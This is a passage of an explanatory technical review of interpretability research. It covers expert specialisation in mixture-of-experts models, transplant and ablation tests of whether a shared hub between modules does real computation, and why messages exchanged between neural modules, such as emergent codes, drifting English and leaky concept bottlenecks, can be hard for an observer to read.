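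Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE completed chemical names, such as those containing "amine", and another closed brackets in LaTeX. An expert in Qwen3 handled the administrative geography of Iran. The researchers concluded that experts specialize in tasks that are narrower than "biology" or "coding" but broader than processing particular words.

Researchers tested descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE by writing 20 sentences for each that should activate it. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", one expert should run on the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among its layer's top eight contributors to the expected word. On control sentences written for other experts, the router didn't choose the expert in 80 per cent of cases.

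Those figures are less impressive than they look. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so an expert's place in the top eight adds little to its having been chosen by the router. A router choosing 8 of 64 experts at random would also leave out any given expert 87.5 per cent of the time. The useful evidence is that the router consistently chose the expert on matching sentences. The test measured contributions to the output but didn't switch experts off, so it does not establish what the model would lose without a given expert.

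### What makes the router choose an expert

Lasy and colleagues studied when the router chooses an expert, rather than when the expert has its greatest effect. They compared the hypothesis that each expert handles one coherent domain, such as medicine, with the hypothesis that each handles several narrow and largely unrelated kinds of text, which they call superposed specialisation. Text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so many topics must share an expert under either hypothesis. The hypotheses differ on whether the topics that share an expert are related.

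There were two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated topics. First, chemical names and legal citations seldom occur together, so an expert can use the same neurons for both with little risk of confusion. Superposition within a network follows the same logic. Second, training penalizes the router for distributing tokens unevenly across experts. If a batch contains text on only a few subjects, this penalty forces the router to spread each subject across many experts.

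To find the narrow topics, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. Each entry, called a feature, ideally stands for one concept. For each expert, the researchers found the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

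If an expert handled one topic, all 20 of its features should fall into one cluster. If features fell into 50 equal clusters at random, the expected number of occupied clusters would be

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

In the deepest layer tested in each model, the measured averages were 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b. On this scale, the experts' features are about a third of the way from a random collection to a single topic, which is clear evidence against one topic per expert.

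The baseline is probably too high, though, because real clusters differ in size. If ten of the 50 clusters held 70 per cent of the features, a random set of 20 would occupy about 13 clusters, and the experts would look closer to random. The count also weights all 20 features equally, so an expert that depends mostly on three related features and slightly on 17 others would look as scattered as one that depends equally on all 20.

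Other work also casts doubt on the idea that each expert handles a single subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that stays the same across domains. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) accepts that experts must receive different inputs to avoid duplicating one another, but argues that how the router groups inputs need not match human categories unless developers train it to.

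Some studies offer apparent counterexamples. In several, some experts run mostly on particular languages, and in another, a model kept most of its ability to write code after researchers removed half its experts. Lasy and colleagues, who discuss these studies, reply that such results show that an expert takes part in a job, but not that it has no others.

### Can both teams be right?

The two main findings are compatible because one expert can contain neurons that respond to different subjects. Among the 1,024 neurons in an OLMoE expert's hidden layer, one could respond only to herbs and spices and another only to instructions in the C programming language. Probing would reveal two clean neurons, while analyzing the router would reveal an expert with two unrelated subjects. Lasy and colleagues make this point about the toy models, where routing can give each expert cleaner weights while the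 choice of expert still depends on a mixture of concepts.

The teams do disagree about whole experts. Herbst and colleagues treat an expert as a unit with one describable task, while Lasy and colleagues say that no single concept describes when the router chooses it. Part of the disagreement comes from different samples. *The Expert Strikes Back* bases its descriptions on the 40 passages, out of two million tokens, where an expert had its strongest effect. An expert in OLMoE receives an eighth of all tokens on average, so nearly all the tokens it processes are outside those passages.

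Another part comes from what counts as one job. In a case where the automatic description failed, an OLMoE expert ran on tokens that followed beginnings such as "up", "off" and "We", in words like "upholstered", "WeWork" and "Wehrmacht". These words span furniture, business and military history, but the expert does one job, which is to continue a word after a common beginning. The clustering in *RouterInterp* groups features by the meaning of their descriptions, so it could count one operation as many topics. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether routing follows the subject of a token or the processing it needs, but it is hard to imagine a single operation that explains their expert for both "medical conditions" and "electronic components".

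As further support for the view that experts perform narrow tasks, Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words that each expert promoted differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. An expert that favoured one broad subject would not produce this gap, but an expert with eleven unrelated narrow jobs would, because its words would be spread across the broad clusters and concentrated in a few narrow ones. The measure therefore can't distinguish their account from superposed specialisation.

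*RouterInterp* also directly compares the two ways of describing experts. Lasy and colleagues wrote descriptions from 45 features per expert and tested them on passages chosen to resemble normal use. The router selected the expert in 15 of these passages and didn't in the other 85.

| Description based on | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the 100 tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
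| Passages where the expert has its strongest effects (the method of Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Features that predict routing (*RouterInterp*) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

These scores can't be compared directly with the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the passages are positive but 0.26 when 15 in 100 are, and the new test also rejected vague matches. Even so, the older method did worse on OLMoE than a plain list of tokens, and 19 per cent of its descriptions there were so narrow that they scored zero.

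The better method is still far from complete. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, its descriptions correctly identified 64 per cent of the passages where the router chose the expert, but only 47 per cent of the passages picked using them were correct. Out of 100 passages, someone using a typical description would pick about 20, of which about 10 would be correct, and would miss about 5 others.

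An expert's label therefore describes fairly well what the expert does at its most active, but it is a poor guide to when the expert is in use. An engineer who disabled the "LaTeX bracket expert" would probably also remove some abilities that the label doesn't cover. Both research teams are more cautious than the plain-language summary of *The Expert Strikes Back*, which suggests that the industry's move towards using fewer modules at once is making AI more transparent by design. Herbst and colleagues advise treating labels as tentative, checking them by ablation, and not relying on interpretability alone to guarantee safety.

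### Models designed to be interpretable

The models above were built for efficiency, so their limits may not apply to models designed for interpretability. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) groups such designs under three strategies.

One way to make a mixture-of-experts model easier to interpret is to simplify the inside of each expert. MoE-X gives its experts wide hidden layers and an activation function, ReLU, that sets negative values to exactly zero, so few neurons are active at once. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) describes tests on chess games and ordinary text, using 8 experts, of which 2 ran at a time. The model was more interpretable than a dense model similar to GPT-2 and than Switch, a standard mixture-of-experts design. It also did better than GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder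 attached, when both had the same total number of parameters. The interpretable neurons in MoE-X do the model's computing, whereas an autoencoder only approximates a model's activity. However, the researchers looked for themes in the experts and described recognisable clusters for four of the eight.

A second strategy is to create enough experts for each to specialise in its own concept. MONET and MxD build hundreds of thousands of experts from a small set of shared parts. For example, 512 first halves and 512 second halves can combine into 262,144 experts. This addresses the shortage of experts that leads to superposed specialisation. But Gao and colleagues warn that having so many experts makes training more sensitive to uneven routing and may leave many of them unused. Lasy and colleagues add that making routing interpretable in this way takes more experts than is efficient.

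The remaining strategy is to train the router to follow human categories, such as tasks or language families. This makes the labels more trustworthy because the developers choose them, but it works only for categories that someone thought of in advance.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) shows that a guarantee built into a model's design can still leave much of the model hard to read. Its experts are rank-1, so each can push the residual stream in only one direction, and the paper calls them monosemantic by construction. When the researchers translated those directions into words, 15 per cent of the experts specialised in one recognisable category, such as time, geography or finance. None of the other 85 per cent corresponded to a single category of that kind.

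Developers of large models have reason to wait for better evidence before adopting these designs. Gao and colleagues note that researchers have tested most of them only at small or moderate scale. Researchers have also relied on indirect measures such as sparsity, which don't guarantee that a person can understand the result.

A small experiment by Luthra (2026) shows how easily such measures can mislead. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* proposes a system of specialist modules with a shared workspace, but tests only whether dividing an analysis tool into modules helps. Luthra left the language model, Mistral-7B, unchanged and recorded its activity on 200 short prompts, 50 each about vision, language, combinations of senses, and reasoning. Luthra then trained one sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on all the prompts, and a separate one with 256 features on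 each subject.

The main result was greater stability, meaning that prompts on the same subject shared more active features. If two prompts each activate 25 features and share 18, the overlap is 18 of 32 distinct features, or 56 per cent. The average overlap was 55.7 per cent with the single autoencoder and 71.1 per cent with the four separate ones. The gain ranged from 3.8 percentage points for language to 25.4 for reasoning.

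The gain in stability could come from the division by subject or simply from the smaller number of features. Luthra trained a single autoencoder with 256 features as a control and claims in the main text that the gain holds at matched capacity, but according to the appendix, nobody measured the control's stability. The smaller autoencoder did score better than the larger one on how strongly features concentrate in particular subjects, even without any division, so size clearly affects such results.

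Only 6.2 per cent of features were exclusive to one subject, little more than the 5.0 ± 1.0 per cent when Luthra assigned prompts at random. The four autoencoders also reconstructed the model's activity slightly less accurately, with an error of 0.0031 against 0.0026. Luthra trained each one on only 50 examples and tested it on the same examples. Luthra also sorted the prompts by hand, whereas a mixture-of-experts model uses a router to do this.

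## Does a built-in hub do the computing it was designed for?

Even when modules have separate jobs, people can learn about a system from its hub only if the modules use what passes through it. If one module works out the whole answer and another relays it, an observer of the hub sees the finished answer but none of the steps behind it.

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, describe a test that distinguishes whether a hub relays information or recombines it. They ran it on a small language model they built for the purpose and on several variants.

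### Room, kitchen or hospital

Suppose a system has to say where the football is. Its holder module records who holds each object, and its location module records where each person is. Jeff holds the football and is in the room. In a system that recombines, the holder module sends "Jeff" through the hub, and the location module looks up Jeff and answers "room". In a system that relays, the holder module also has access to the locations. It works out "room" itself and sends that through the hub, and the location module repeats it. Both systems answer correctly and both fail when the hub is off, so neither accuracy nor ablation can distinguish them.

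An ordinary transplant doesn't distinguish a system that recombines from one that relays either. In a second input, the donor, Bill holds the football and everybody is where they were before. Bill is in the hospital, so the donor's answer is "hospital". If the researchers put the donor's message into the original run, both systems answer "hospital", because the one that recombines receives "Bill" and looks him up, while the one that relays receives "hospital" and repeats it.

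He and Wu solved this by changing the donor's locations as well. In their donor, Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen, while in the original input he is in the hospital. Each of the three possible uses of the message would now lead to a different answer.

| What the location module does with the transplanted message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room, the original answer |
| Relays it | Kitchen, the donor's answer |
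| Recombines it with its own records | Hospital, where Bill is in the original input |

They call "hospital" the hybrid answer because it combines the donor's holder with the original locations. It is wrong for both inputs, so the system can't get it by copying. The researchers test only pairs of inputs for which the facts give three different answers, and they select these pairs without looking at the model's output.

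Earlier research on how language models look things up used similar designs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested whether an internal state held an answer or a pointer to the answer's place in the text. Because ordinary swaps could not distinguish the two, the researchers swapped in a state from a donor text whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the original text. The model did not answer "cod", so the state must have held a pointer, which now had nothing to point to. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) shows that a model can also use both. Swapping states in one range of layers redirected the model to a different place in the text, while swapping them in later layers replaced the answer itself.

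To check their test, He and Wu also built small networks, each wired to permit only relay or only recombination. All of them answered every question correctly with the hub and did badly without it. The transplant produced the donor's answer in all 2,048 relay cases and the hybrid answer in all 2,048 recombination cases.

### A language model with divided records

The main model, AFGW, has 6.9 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. It answers questions about invented worlds of four people, four objects and four places. Each fact is a short record, such as who holds an object or where a person is. Some questions need one record, while others, like the football question, need one of each kind.

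AFGW has four recurrent modules. One can read only the holder records and another only the location records, and the remaining two have no records at all. The model encodes each record separately, so facts cannot leak from one record to another before the modules read them. For every word of the answer, the modules go through four rounds:

1. Every module receives the hub's current content, which is empty at the start.
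2. The two reading modules form queries from that content, the question and their own state, and use them to look up records.
3. Every module updates its state and writes a packet of 640 numbers.
4. The packets compete, and a weighted sum of them becomes the hub's content for the next round.

The competition follows the pattern of other trainable hubs:

scoreₑ = (s · kₑ) / √128

π = softmax(score₀, score₁, score₂, score₃, score of an empty packet)

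b(next) = π₀p₀ + π₁p₁ + π₂p₂ + π₃p₃

The vector s is computed by the model from the question and the hub's current content, kₑ is a key describing module e's state, pₑ is that module's packet, and b is the broadcast. The empty packet lets the model broadcast very little when no module has anything useful.

The module that answers is called the receiver. For the football question, it is the location module. The output layer can use the question, the words produced so far, the receiver's state and the receiver's last look-up, but it cannot read the hub. He and Wu decided which module reads which records and which one answers. Training rewarded only correct final answers, so the model had to learn what to send and how to use it.

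The competition contributed less than the theory suggests. He and Wu measured it in four models with the same design but less training data. In the round that matters most, the router gave the module with the needed fact an average weight of 0.956 to 0.995, and the weights hardly varied between inputs, so the router behaved more like a fixed schedule than a competition. Models trained with all five weights fixed at 0.2 were as accurate and still recombined, though the message was spread over several rounds.

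### Four tests

Each test requires stronger evidence than the one before, and the first is whether the models depend on the hub. He and Wu replaced the broadcast with zeros in every round and compared the answers. On questions that need both kinds of record, the four main models' accuracy fell from 98 to 24 per cent. On questions that need one record, it fell only from 99 to 98 per cent.

Because the hub is the only link between the modules, the researchers could also calculate how well a model could do without it. With the hub off, the answer depends only on the question and the receiver's own records, so inputs that agree in both must get the same answer. If three such inputs have the correct answers "room", "room" and "kitchen", the model can get at most two right. A model that made the best use of the receiver's records alone would be expected to answer 46 to 53 per cent of the test questions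 correctly. With the hub off, the actual models did about half as well, so they had learned to depend on the hub more than the wiring required.

In the four models with less training data, replacing the broadcast with an average broadcast or with the broadcast from a random other input did about as much damage as replacing it with zeros. The damage therefore does not seem to happen because the zeros are unfamiliar.

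The next test uses the three-answer transplant to check whether the receiver computes with the content. The researchers replaced the holder module's packet from the third round, which the receiver reads in the fourth. The models then gave the hybrid answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases, or 97.2 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent without the transplant. They gave the donor's answer in 1.0 per cent and kept the original answer in 0.7 per cent. Transplanting the packet from the fourth round, which no module reads, changed nothing. Most of the misses were mistakes that the same model also made when given the hybrid facts directly as input. Its outputs under the two conditions matched in 2,021 cases.

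In a third test, He and Wu examined whether the message changes the queries the receiver uses to look up records or enters the receiver's state directly. When they kept the transplanted message but restored the queries from the undisturbed run, the output returned to the original in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. They then kept the original message and installed only the queries from the transplant run, which reproduced the transplant's full effect, again in 2,047 cases.

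Both steps are necessary. If the answer changed only when the message and the queries both changed, restoring the original queries would undo the effect and seem to prove that the queries cause it, but installing the changed queries alone would not change the answer.

The queries evidently specify a person. After the transplant, the share of the receiver's final look-up that went to the needed record, Bill's, rose from 0.01 to between 0.52 and 0.63. When another donor gave the football to a third person, Cara, installing the resulting queries produced the answer for Cara in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 cases without them. Random changes of the same size to the queries left 93 to 97 per cent of the original transplant's effect in place. AFGW's hub therefore selects whose record the location module fetches, rather than working out where the football is. This is close to Shanahan's picture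 of the workspace as a communications network whose modules do the computing.

The last test checks whether several modules use the same message, as a broadcast requires. He and Wu trained two more models in which a single module has the holder records and three receivers have records of people's locations, colours and access rights. One transplanted packet should then change all three answers, each in its own way. All three receivers gave their hybrid answers together in 84 per cent of 1,024 cases, compared with 3 per cent without the transplant, and there was no case in which all three copied the donor. The models got all three answers right together only about 85 per cent of the time in normal use, so the transplant result was close to its ceiling. Changing what one receiver looked up did not affect the other two.

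### Training data can turn recombination into relay

In AFGW, the holder module cannot relay the answer because it has no location records. He and Wu therefore trained four models in which the holder module could read both kinds of record. These models still recombined, with hybrid answers in 97 per cent of cases. When He and Wu altered the location module's records, the answers changed to match, but altering the holder module's copy of the same facts had almost no effect.

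They then trained two models that differed only in their data. In both, the holder module had all the records and the output layer no longer favoured the receiver's own look-ups. For one model, they redrew the receiver's location records at random on every training question that needed both kinds of fact, but kept the correct answer the same. This made those records useless during training, so only the holder module could work out the answer. Both models had intact records during testing.

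The two models were equally accurate, with at least 511 of 512 answers correct, and both failed without the hub. An ordinary transplant made both give the donor's answer in all 512 cases. But in the three-answer transplant, the model trained on scrambled records gave the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other model gave the hybrid answer in all 512. So the wiring allowed either computation, and the training data determined which one the model learned.

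Redrawing the records in only a quarter of those training questions was enough to make all four trained models relay, in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. This matters for interpretability because one unreliable data source could move a module's job elsewhere. The receiver would still be labeled the location module in the design and would still take part in every answer, but another part of the model would have worked out the location before the message arrived.

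### A hub that the modules did not need

Another pair of models made almost no use of the broadcast. Much like AFGW, they had four recurrent modules, four rounds, packets that competed to enter the hub, and a broadcast to every module. But one module could read all the records, and the output layer could read the hub directly. The task used short stories in which people pick things up and move around.

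Both models answered every test question correctly. When all the values the modules received from the hub were replaced with zeros, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct. Inserting a donor's broadcast in all four rounds changed none of the 2,048 outputs. The module with all the records looked up the holder, kept the name in its private state and then looked up the location.

The output layer still took part of the answer from the hub. When He and Wu zeroed the hub for both the modules and the output layer, correct answers fell to 1,534 of 2,048. An engineer who ran only that ablation would see accuracy drop by a quarter and might conclude that the modules needed to communicate.

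The same problem occurs in systems where the channel is not a hub. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves et al., 2026) tested four models that answer questions about pictures. Before answering, each model generates a few vectors that are meant to serve as mental images. The researchers replaced these vectors with zeros, noise or material from unrelated pictures, or skipped them. For every model on both main benchmarks, at least one of these changes kept accuracy within 2 percentage points of the original.

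Viveiros and colleagues traced this to the training data. The vectors usually represented a cropped part of the picture, which the model could already see, so it could learn the task without using them. When they masked that part of the picture in training, accuracy depended on the vectors, reaching 75 per cent with correct ones and 59 to 61 per cent with uninformative ones. Better data was not enough on a puzzle about rotating shapes, where a model scored 86 per cent with correct vectors supplied by the researchers but only 33 per cent with vectors it generated itself. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

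Language models that reason in vectors instead of words provide similar evidence. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that swapping these vectors between questions affected the answers far less than swapping written reasoning steps. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) reports that when a two-agent system was trained without one of its training goals, the receiving agent learned to ignore its partner's messages and rely on the written task. Performance fell back towards that of a single agent.

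### What ablation can miss

Ablation can also make a channel seem less important than it is. He and Wu gave AFGW a second trainable link between the two reading modules and switched the hub off in half of the training examples, so that the model had to work with either route. With the hub zeroed, the two resulting models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers. A transplant through the hub changed 76 and 134 answers to the hybrid, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. The hub carried content that the receiver used, but the other route could replace the hub.

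The result also depended on the kind of ablation. The models lost 96 and 84 correct answers when the hub's content was replaced with content from another input, many more than when it was replaced with zeros. The models had seen zeros throughout training and had learned to work with them.

Researchers use several kinds of ablation for this reason. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) distinguishes zero ablation, mean ablation (inserting the part's average activity) and resample ablation (inserting its activity from another input). Zero is an arbitrary choice, since nothing guarantees that a network treats zero as neutral. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different kinds on a single scale. They compared pairs of statements that differ only in being true or false, and measured a neuron's activity on both. If v is the value that an ablation inserts,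 then

dose = 2 × (m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the two activities, and Δ is the activity on the partner statement minus the activity on the present one. A dose of 1 is normal operation, 0 removes the true-or-false signal, and −1 replaces it with the partner's signal. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4 and Δ is −4, so inserting 4 gives a dose of 0. But zero ablation gives 2 × (4 − 0) / (−4) = −2, so it does more than remove the signal for "true". It pushes the neuron further towards "false" than a false statement would.

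Other parts of a network may also make up for an ablated one. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used a known example from GPT-2, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model prefers "Mary" to "John" by a margin of 2.57. Three attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) help to write the name, but ablating all three reduces the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Their method measures each head's importance twice, before and after the main heads are gone:

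growth = effect of ablating the head with the main heads removed − effect with them present

A backup head has little effect in the intact model and a large one once the heads it backs up are switched off. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew separated the eight known backups from the rest with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Engineers could test a hub the same way by switching it off and checking whether any side channel becomes more important.

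Researchers disagree about what these backups do. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant parts that ablation activates. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many already oppose the main signal in normal operation, and that ablation only weakens this opposition. In four newer language models, 68 of the 81 units they studied responded almost linearly to the dose, whereas a backup that switches on would produce a jump. On either account, a small loss after ablation is poor evidence that the network was not using the part.

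Removing a component can improve a model's accuracy even when the model uses that component. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, studied small language models that reason through a few vectors, called latent thoughts. One model answered 30.8 per cent of arithmetic questions correctly with its thoughts and 39.1 per cent after the researchers removed them. Yet when they ran the model on a different question and inserted all the thoughts from the original one, the output moved back towards the original answer, more than it did when they restored any other part of the input. The thoughts influenced the answers strongly and sometimes for the worse. Aswal and colleagues therefore treat use as a matter of degree.

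### How far the evidence reaches

AFGW is an easy system to test. He and Wu know every fact in its world, so they can calculate the three answers exactly, whereas nobody may be able to say what the right hybrid answer to a medical or legal question is. They also know every path from the hub to the output, which is rarely true of a large model.

The tests did work in some harder conditions. The main models, trained on worlds with four entities of each kind, correctly answered 973 of 1,024 questions about worlds with eight, and the transplant also worked there. The tests gave the same result on small models with direct messages between modules and on a hub with slots like that of Goyal and colleagues. Nobody has tested Goyal and colleagues' networks this way.

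In their furthest extension, He and Wu tested an ordinary language model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The model first named the owner of an object, then saw a table of names and locker codes and had to give that owner's code. The researchers replaced the internal state at the name with one from a donor conversation. After the swap, the model gave the donor owner's code from the original table in 71 of 128 cases, up from 12. Restoring or installing the pattern of attention to the table had the expected effect in 70 of the 72 cases that changed, compared with 2 of 72 for random patterns.

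That result is weaker than 97 per cent, and it is little evidence about hubs. The researchers designed the task so they knew in advance which word carried the message and where the model would look for the code. The model also had other routes to the answer, since it still got 69 answers right after they ablated the name, down from 100. The experiment shows that the method can work in a pretrained model once someone has found a message and its reader.

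The evidence on AFGW comes from one preprint by two researchers. They fixed the test questions and the analysis before evaluating the main models, and they repeated the tests on a second set of worlds. But the worlds share one simple grammar, and the task suits a look-up, in which one module supplies a name and another finds its record. It remains open whether a receiver would use a broadcast the same way if it had to weigh conflicting evidence or plan several steps ahead.

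### Preventing bypass

To make the hub do the computing, a designer has to divide the information so that no module can finish the task alone. In AFGW, this means separate records and separate encoding. The designer also has to block other routes, including direct links between modules and any path that lets the output layer read the hub without going through a receiver. CTM-AI and the transformer with mechanisms that Goyal and colleagues tested both leave such routes open.

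These boundaries guarantee that a model needs its hub, but a model can come to rely on its hub without them. When He and Wu let AFGW's receiver read both kinds of record, it could have answered alone, but it still used the hub and lost 75 percentage points without it. A side link between the modules, which was set to zero at the start, also stayed unused after training. The single-reader models, which bypassed their broadcast, differed from AFGW in task and earlier training as well as wiring, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. The wiring does determine what a model could do without the hub, and engineers can calculate that before training.

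Wiring cannot prevent relay when the sender has enough information to work out the answer. A designer can withhold that information, as in AFGW. Otherwise, much depends on the training data, which should give each module reliable information of its own and make the messages useful to the modules that receive them. The data can change which module does the computing without changing accuracy, so engineers would need to repeat the three-answer transplant after further training.

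Dividing the information makes the model depend on its hub, which makes the hub worth inspecting but also a single point of failure. AFGW's accuracy on questions that need both kinds of record falls to 24 per cent without the hub. The models in which one module read everything answered every question and would have lost little if the broadcast had failed.

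## Can an observer read the messages that modules exchange?

He and Wu could interpret the messages in AFGW's hub because they had invented every fact in its world. The operator of a working system doesn't have that advantage. To read the hub, the operator must know what a message means and whether the modules that receive it act on that meaning, and accuracy scores don't show either of these things.

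Modules can exchange codes that develop in training, either vectors or arbitrary symbols. They can also exchange concepts that a designer has named in advance, such as "has fur", or, if they are language models, ordinary text. Named concepts and text look much easier to read than codes, but training can lead modules to use them in ways that don't match their usual meanings.

### Codes that develop in training

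In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues trained two small networks to play a guessing game. The answerer saw one of 64 objects, each with a colour, a style and a shape that could take four values apiece. The questioner saw only a task, such as "find the colour and the shape". The networks each sent one symbol per round for two rounds, and then the questioner guessed. The symbols had no meaning at the start, and both networks earned the same reward for a correct guess.

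With 64 symbols each, the networks solved the game for every object in training, but the answerer mostly ignored the questions. Two rounds of 64 symbols allow 64 × 64 = 4,096 messages, enough to give every object its own code. A red, filled triangle had at least two, "14, 31" and "40, 1". The networks had no agreed codes for new objects, and the questioner got both attributes right for only 25.6 per cent of them.

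The researchers then cut the vocabularies to three symbols for the questioner, enough for one per attribute, and 12 for the answerer, enough for one per value. The networks still didn't assign the symbols that way. The questioner's first symbol stood for a pair of attributes, and the answerer's second symbol had no meaning apart from the first.

A readable code appeared only when the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Four symbols over two rounds allow 16 messages, enough to give each of the 16 possible answers to a task its own message. But without memory, the answerer couldn't tell the rounds apart, so each symbol had to work the same way in both. The questioner now used Y to ask for the shape and X to ask for the colour. The answerer's 1 meant "triangle" after Y and "blue" after X. With this dictionary, a person can predict the exchange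 about an object that neither network has seen. The networks also did better on new objects, getting 74.4 per cent right, although the test included only about 13 objects.

Kottur and colleagues could choose the right restrictions because they knew how many attributes and values their world contained. The designer of a hub for images or medical records wouldn't know this, and too small a vocabulary would lose information the modules need.

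### Messages that the receiver ignores

A dictionary that links messages to the sender's behaviour can still mislead an observer about the receiver. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of networks on games in which a table of payoffs set the rewards for their actions. The table changed every round, and both networks saw it and exchanged messages before acting.

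One common measure of communication is speaker consistency, which is how much a network's message reveals about its own next action:

speaker consistency = the sum over all actions a and messages m of p(a, m) × log(p(a, m) / (p(a) × p(m)))

Here p(a, m) is how often action a and message m occur together. If a network takes two actions equally often and always sends A before one and B before the other, the score is log 2, or 0.69. If its messages are unrelated to its actions, the score is 0. The trained networks scored 0.20 in games with two actions, and the messages from one of them appeared to indicate its moves.

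Lowe and colleagues then trained new networks and replaced every message with a random symbol before it reached the receiver. The senders still scored 0.20, even though their messages could not have helped the receiver. The pattern arose because the same internal layers fed both the action and the message, and learning to choose an action sorted the states in those layers by action. When the researchers gave messages a separate network, the score fell to 0.03.

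The researchers measured what they called the causal influence of communication by putting each possible message into the same game and checking whether the receiver's action probabilities changed. The message made almost no difference in 89 per cent of the games with two actions and 99.9 per cent of those with eight. The receiver could predict its opponent's action about as well from the payoff table alone.

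An observer could still have used these messages to predict the sender's behavior, which has some value for monitoring, but would have been wrong to conclude that the two networks were coordinating. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2020 review, also treats causal influence as the appropriate test of whether a receiver uses a message. He and Wu's three-answer transplant adds a check on what the receiver does with the message.

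### English that drifts

Starting from a human language seems to avoid the problem of invented codes. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) tested how long the language survives further training. One network translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. After training both on human translations, they trained the two together and rewarded the first only when its English helped the second produce the right German.

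The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100, rose from 16.30 to 24.51 for the German and fell from 27.18 to 12.38 for the English. For a sentence about an old man in a black jacket, the English message became "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by five more copies of "table". The second network still produced a German sentence about an older man in black looking at the table. In one trained pair, "punk" had come to mean "child". It appeared in 15 of the 35 messages where a human translator had written "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words.

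Rewarding fluent English as well raised the English score to between 21.6 and 25.1, depending on the text used to judge fluency. But fluent messages can still lose their meaning, as when the message about the old man became a nearly normal sentence that left out the colour of his jacket. When the researchers also rewarded messages that matched a photograph of the scene, the colour returned, and the best English score was 26.2, close to the starting score.

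The pairs trained with both extra rewards kept their English readable and also translated better into German, scoring about 28 compared with 24.5 for the unconstrained pairs. Drift was therefore a poor solution that training happened to find. This may not hold for every task, since an English intermediary suits translation between two European languages unusually well, and many other subjects have no check as convenient as photographs.

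### Concepts with names

A concept bottleneck model has two modules and a narrow channel between them. The concept predictor takes an input, such as a photograph of an animal, and estimates the probability of each item on a list written by people, such as "has fur" or "has claws". The label predictor receives only those estimates and uses them to identify the animal. A person can read the estimates, correct a mistake and get a revised answer.

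Suppose a concept predictor passes scores for only two concepts, "fur" and "tail", to a label predictor. Cats and dogs have both, so the label predictor shouldn't be able to tell them apart. But if the modules train together, the concept predictor can give cats 0.92 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and dogs the reverse, so the label predictor can identify the animal by comparing the two scores. The scores still look correct, since every animal has fur and a tail. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) uses a similar example to explain leakage, the passing of information that the concept names don't describe.

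Leakage also undermines human corrections. If a person confirms that a dog has fur and sets that value to 1, fur scores higher than tail and the model wrongly answers "cat".

The training objective explains why this happens. Joint training maximises

λ × log p(concepts | image) + log p(label | image)

where λ sets how much accurate concepts matter compared with accurate labels. Shifting the fur estimate by 0.02 costs almost nothing in the first term and gains a lot in the second. A small λ makes the exchange even more attractive.

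Hard concepts, which the label predictor receives only as yes or no, prevent this kind of leakage, but accuracy falls when the list is incomplete. Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of extra yes-or-no values that have no names. They also let the model predict each concept in the light of the earlier ones, so that it could learn, for example, that fur rules out scales. With these changes, hard models became competitive with leaky ones, and their concepts were more accurate. The side channel may be unreadable, but the operator can turn it off and can estimate how much the model depends on it:

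completeness = I(label; concepts) / I(label; concepts and image)

If the concepts alone provide 1.5 bits of information about the label, and the image and concepts together provide 2 bits, completeness is 0.75, so a quarter of the useful information is missing from the readable list.

Leakage is easy to miss because accuracy doesn't suffer. According to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), one model recognised the class "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its concept "young". The paper also describes a test. Researchers take the concepts least related to the label and train one simple classifier on their true values and another on the model's estimates:

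gap = F1 from the estimates − F1 from the true values

If the true values give an F1 of 0.55 and the estimates give 0.75, the estimates contain something that their names don't explain.

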